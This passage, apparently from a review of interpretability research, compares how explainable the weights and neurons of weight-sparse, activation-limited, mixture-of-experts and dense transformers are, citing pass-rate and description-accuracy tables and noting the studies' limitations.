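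Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. Restoring it at the selected tokens reduces the loss to 2.3401, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else reduces the loss only to 2.3409, so the inverse is 0.1. A weight passes if recovery is at least 0.75, the inverse is at most 0.25 and the function selects at most half of all tokens.

The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed. The robust test uses ten new samples of text, and a weight must have a high average score that is also clearly above the level for uninterpretable weights:

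| Model | Text used to write the function | One new sample | Robust test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model of Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The robust rate was 9.6% for the model with sparse weights and 1.5% for the one without.

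The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match any column in the table. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, which appears to be an earlier abstract of the same study, gives 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones, and these ranges match the results for one new sample. The paper doesn't explain the 12% to 31% range, which may come from another version of the analysis, so the robust rates are safer to use. All the rates also depend on which language model writes the functions. Using a different one changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

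Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also conclude that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, but this majority includes the zero weights, which make up 98% to 99% of the total and need no explanation.

Sparse models have more weights with a large individual effect, and such weights are easier to describe. About a quarter of these high-impact weights passed the robust test, while the dense models had very few high-impact weights. But sparse models also did better when the researchers compared weights with effects of similar size, so larger effects don't explain the whole difference.

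A weight can pass the test without having a single meaning. Many functions list tokens, such as "th", "ode" and "b", so a weight that matters for several unrelated tokens could pass with a function that lists them all. The test also shows when a weight matters, but not what it computes. A weight with a clear role can also fail, because the functions can't easily express meaning or depend on distant text. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best score was −0.98 when functions could use only the current token and 0.83 when they could also use the preceding ones.

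Individual weights can also reveal conditions that a description of the whole neuron leaves out. A neuron in the code model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Some of these weights matter for one-digit numbers, and others for two-digit or three-digit ones. A neuron in Drori's sparse model responds to verbs of speech, such as "whispered". Some of its weights raise its activation on these verbs, some lower it on verbs of thought, such as "believed", and others respond to punctuation.

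### The cost, and bridges to ordinary models

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors multiply large blocks of numbers quickly but can't efficiently skip zeros scattered throughout a matrix. Many neurons also become inactive during training. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

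They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, which translate activations between the two models before every attention and MLP layer. The training rewards accurate translation and also requires that a computation started in one model and finished in the other give nearly the same predictions as the dense model.

In one test, the dense model read a double-quoted string. The researchers moved the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark towards its value for a single-quoted string, then used a bridge to translate this change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar change to a channel for lines that should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These two preliminary examples show that bridges can carry an intervention from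 one model to the other, but they don't show that both models use the same circuits.

Another approach makes a trained model's weights sparse without training a new model. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a dense weight matrix W as a product AB, where most entries of A and B are zero. This creates intermediate units that each connect to only a few inputs and a few outputs. In tests on models with up to 27 billion parameters, circuits of these units needed fewer connections than transcoder circuits to preserve the model's predictions equally well. The method also used less than 1% as much data as transcoders. But the new units are steps within a matrix multiplication, so the model's own neurons remain as polysemantic as before.

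### Limiting activations instead

Before weight-sparse training, researchers had tried to separate features by making neurons compete. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues introduced softmax linear units (SoLU), which replace the usual activation function with

SoLU(u) = u × softmax(u)

Here u lists the inputs to all the neurons in a layer, and each neuron's input is multiplied separately. With two neurons, SoLU turns (4, 1) into (3.81, 0.05), so a strongly active neuron almost completely suppresses a weaker one. More neurons became interpretable with SoLU, but as Barez and colleagues explain, the weak activations still mixed many features. A later normalisation step could enlarge these activations again, so the model could still use the mixed information.

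A hard limit sets these weak activations to exactly zero. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained five-layer models on short children's stories and allowed only eight neurons per MLP layer to be active on each token. They then had another language model describe 100 randomly chosen neurons and use each description to decide which of 20 new examples would activate the neuron:

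| Model | Neurons per layer | Accuracy of the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dense model | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense model with the same loss as the sparse one | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense model with the same width as the sparse one | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Eight active neurons per layer | 8,192 | 0.866 |

Guessing would give 0.5, and the dense models scored only slightly better, so the test distinguishes between kinds of neurons. The dense model of the same width scored much lower, so most of the improvement comes from limiting the activations. The researchers examined 20 neurons in the sparse model by hand and found a specific concept for every one.

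This result seems to contradict Bricken and colleagues, who found that neurons stayed polysemantic when only a few could be active at once. Width may explain the difference. Each layer in the sparse model has 32 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and eight times as many as in the dense model with the same loss. But Korznikov and colleagues scored only one sparse model, so they didn't test whether a narrower one would also have clean neurons. The simple vocabulary of children's stories probably also helps keep the neurons clean.

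They also trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each dense neuron combined about 150 of the sparse neurons. Since the researchers knew the original sparse neurons, this is unusually direct evidence that a smaller layer can compress many neurons into fewer, polysemantic ones.

The essay *Training for Interpretability* describes a similar but weaker comparison by one person. The author trained a model of about 30 million parameters on the same kind of stories, once for each setting, and measured polysemanticity by how evenly a neuron's activity was spread over categories of text:

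| Method | Change in polysemanticity | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on correlated neurons | about +15% | about 1.5 |
| Direct penalty on polysemanticity | about −20% | about 0.5 |
| L1 penalty on activations | about −5% | 3 |
| Only the largest 10% of activations allowed | about −30% | 0.7 |

The ordinary model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain its predictions are, was 19.8. The penalty on correlated neurons reduced their correlations by about 40% but made them more polysemantic. This is plausible because rotating features can produce uncorrelated neurons that each mix several features. The direct penalty's success is less informative because that penalty trains the model on the same quantity that the evaluation measures.

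Each setting was run only once, so none of these differences is reliable. In a manual check of 20 neurons per model, the author judged nine clearly monosemantic in the model that allowed only the largest 10% of activations, compared with five in the ordinary model. About 35% of the first model's neurons were never active on the test text. The essay is useful mainly because its finding about which method works best agrees with the stronger results of Korznikov and colleagues.

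### Other losses and expert layers

Chang, Deng and Chen (2025), in *SAFR*, used the training loss to separate some features and mix others. Their loss discourages overlap between the vectors of important words and those of other words, but encourages it between the vectors of words that the attention layer connects strongly. They tested it on a one-layer transformer that classifies film reviews.

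Their score measures how much accuracy falls after they delete the 30% of words with the highest capacity. On one set of reviews, accuracy fell by 18.2 percentage points, whereas in the ordinary model it rose by 3.2. About half of the gain in the score came from an added layer that selects important words, since that layer alone produced a fall of 9.3 points. The score shows whether capacity identifies important words, but not what any neuron responds to. Like the topographic penalty of Ranka and colleagues, the penalty on overlap doesn't depend on the choice of axes, so it doesn't favour monosemantic neurons.

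Mixture-of-experts models also use only part of a network at a time. They divide an MLP layer into several smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Most weights within each expert are nonzero. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) studies toy models with 100 features and ten experts. In these models, the router generally sent fewer inputs overall to experts with more monosemantic features, but used those experts much more often when those features were present.

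*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) tested language models with the kind of sparse probe that Gurnee and colleagues applied to Pythia. A single neuron in an expert layer often detected a concept almost perfectly, while single neurons in dense models did much worse. The difference was smaller when probes could use several neurons. The paper concludes that experts' neurons are closer to monosemantic, but sparse probes can miss other inputs that activate the same neuron. Korznikov and colleagues, citing other work, describe the units in models with expert layers as still polysemantic.
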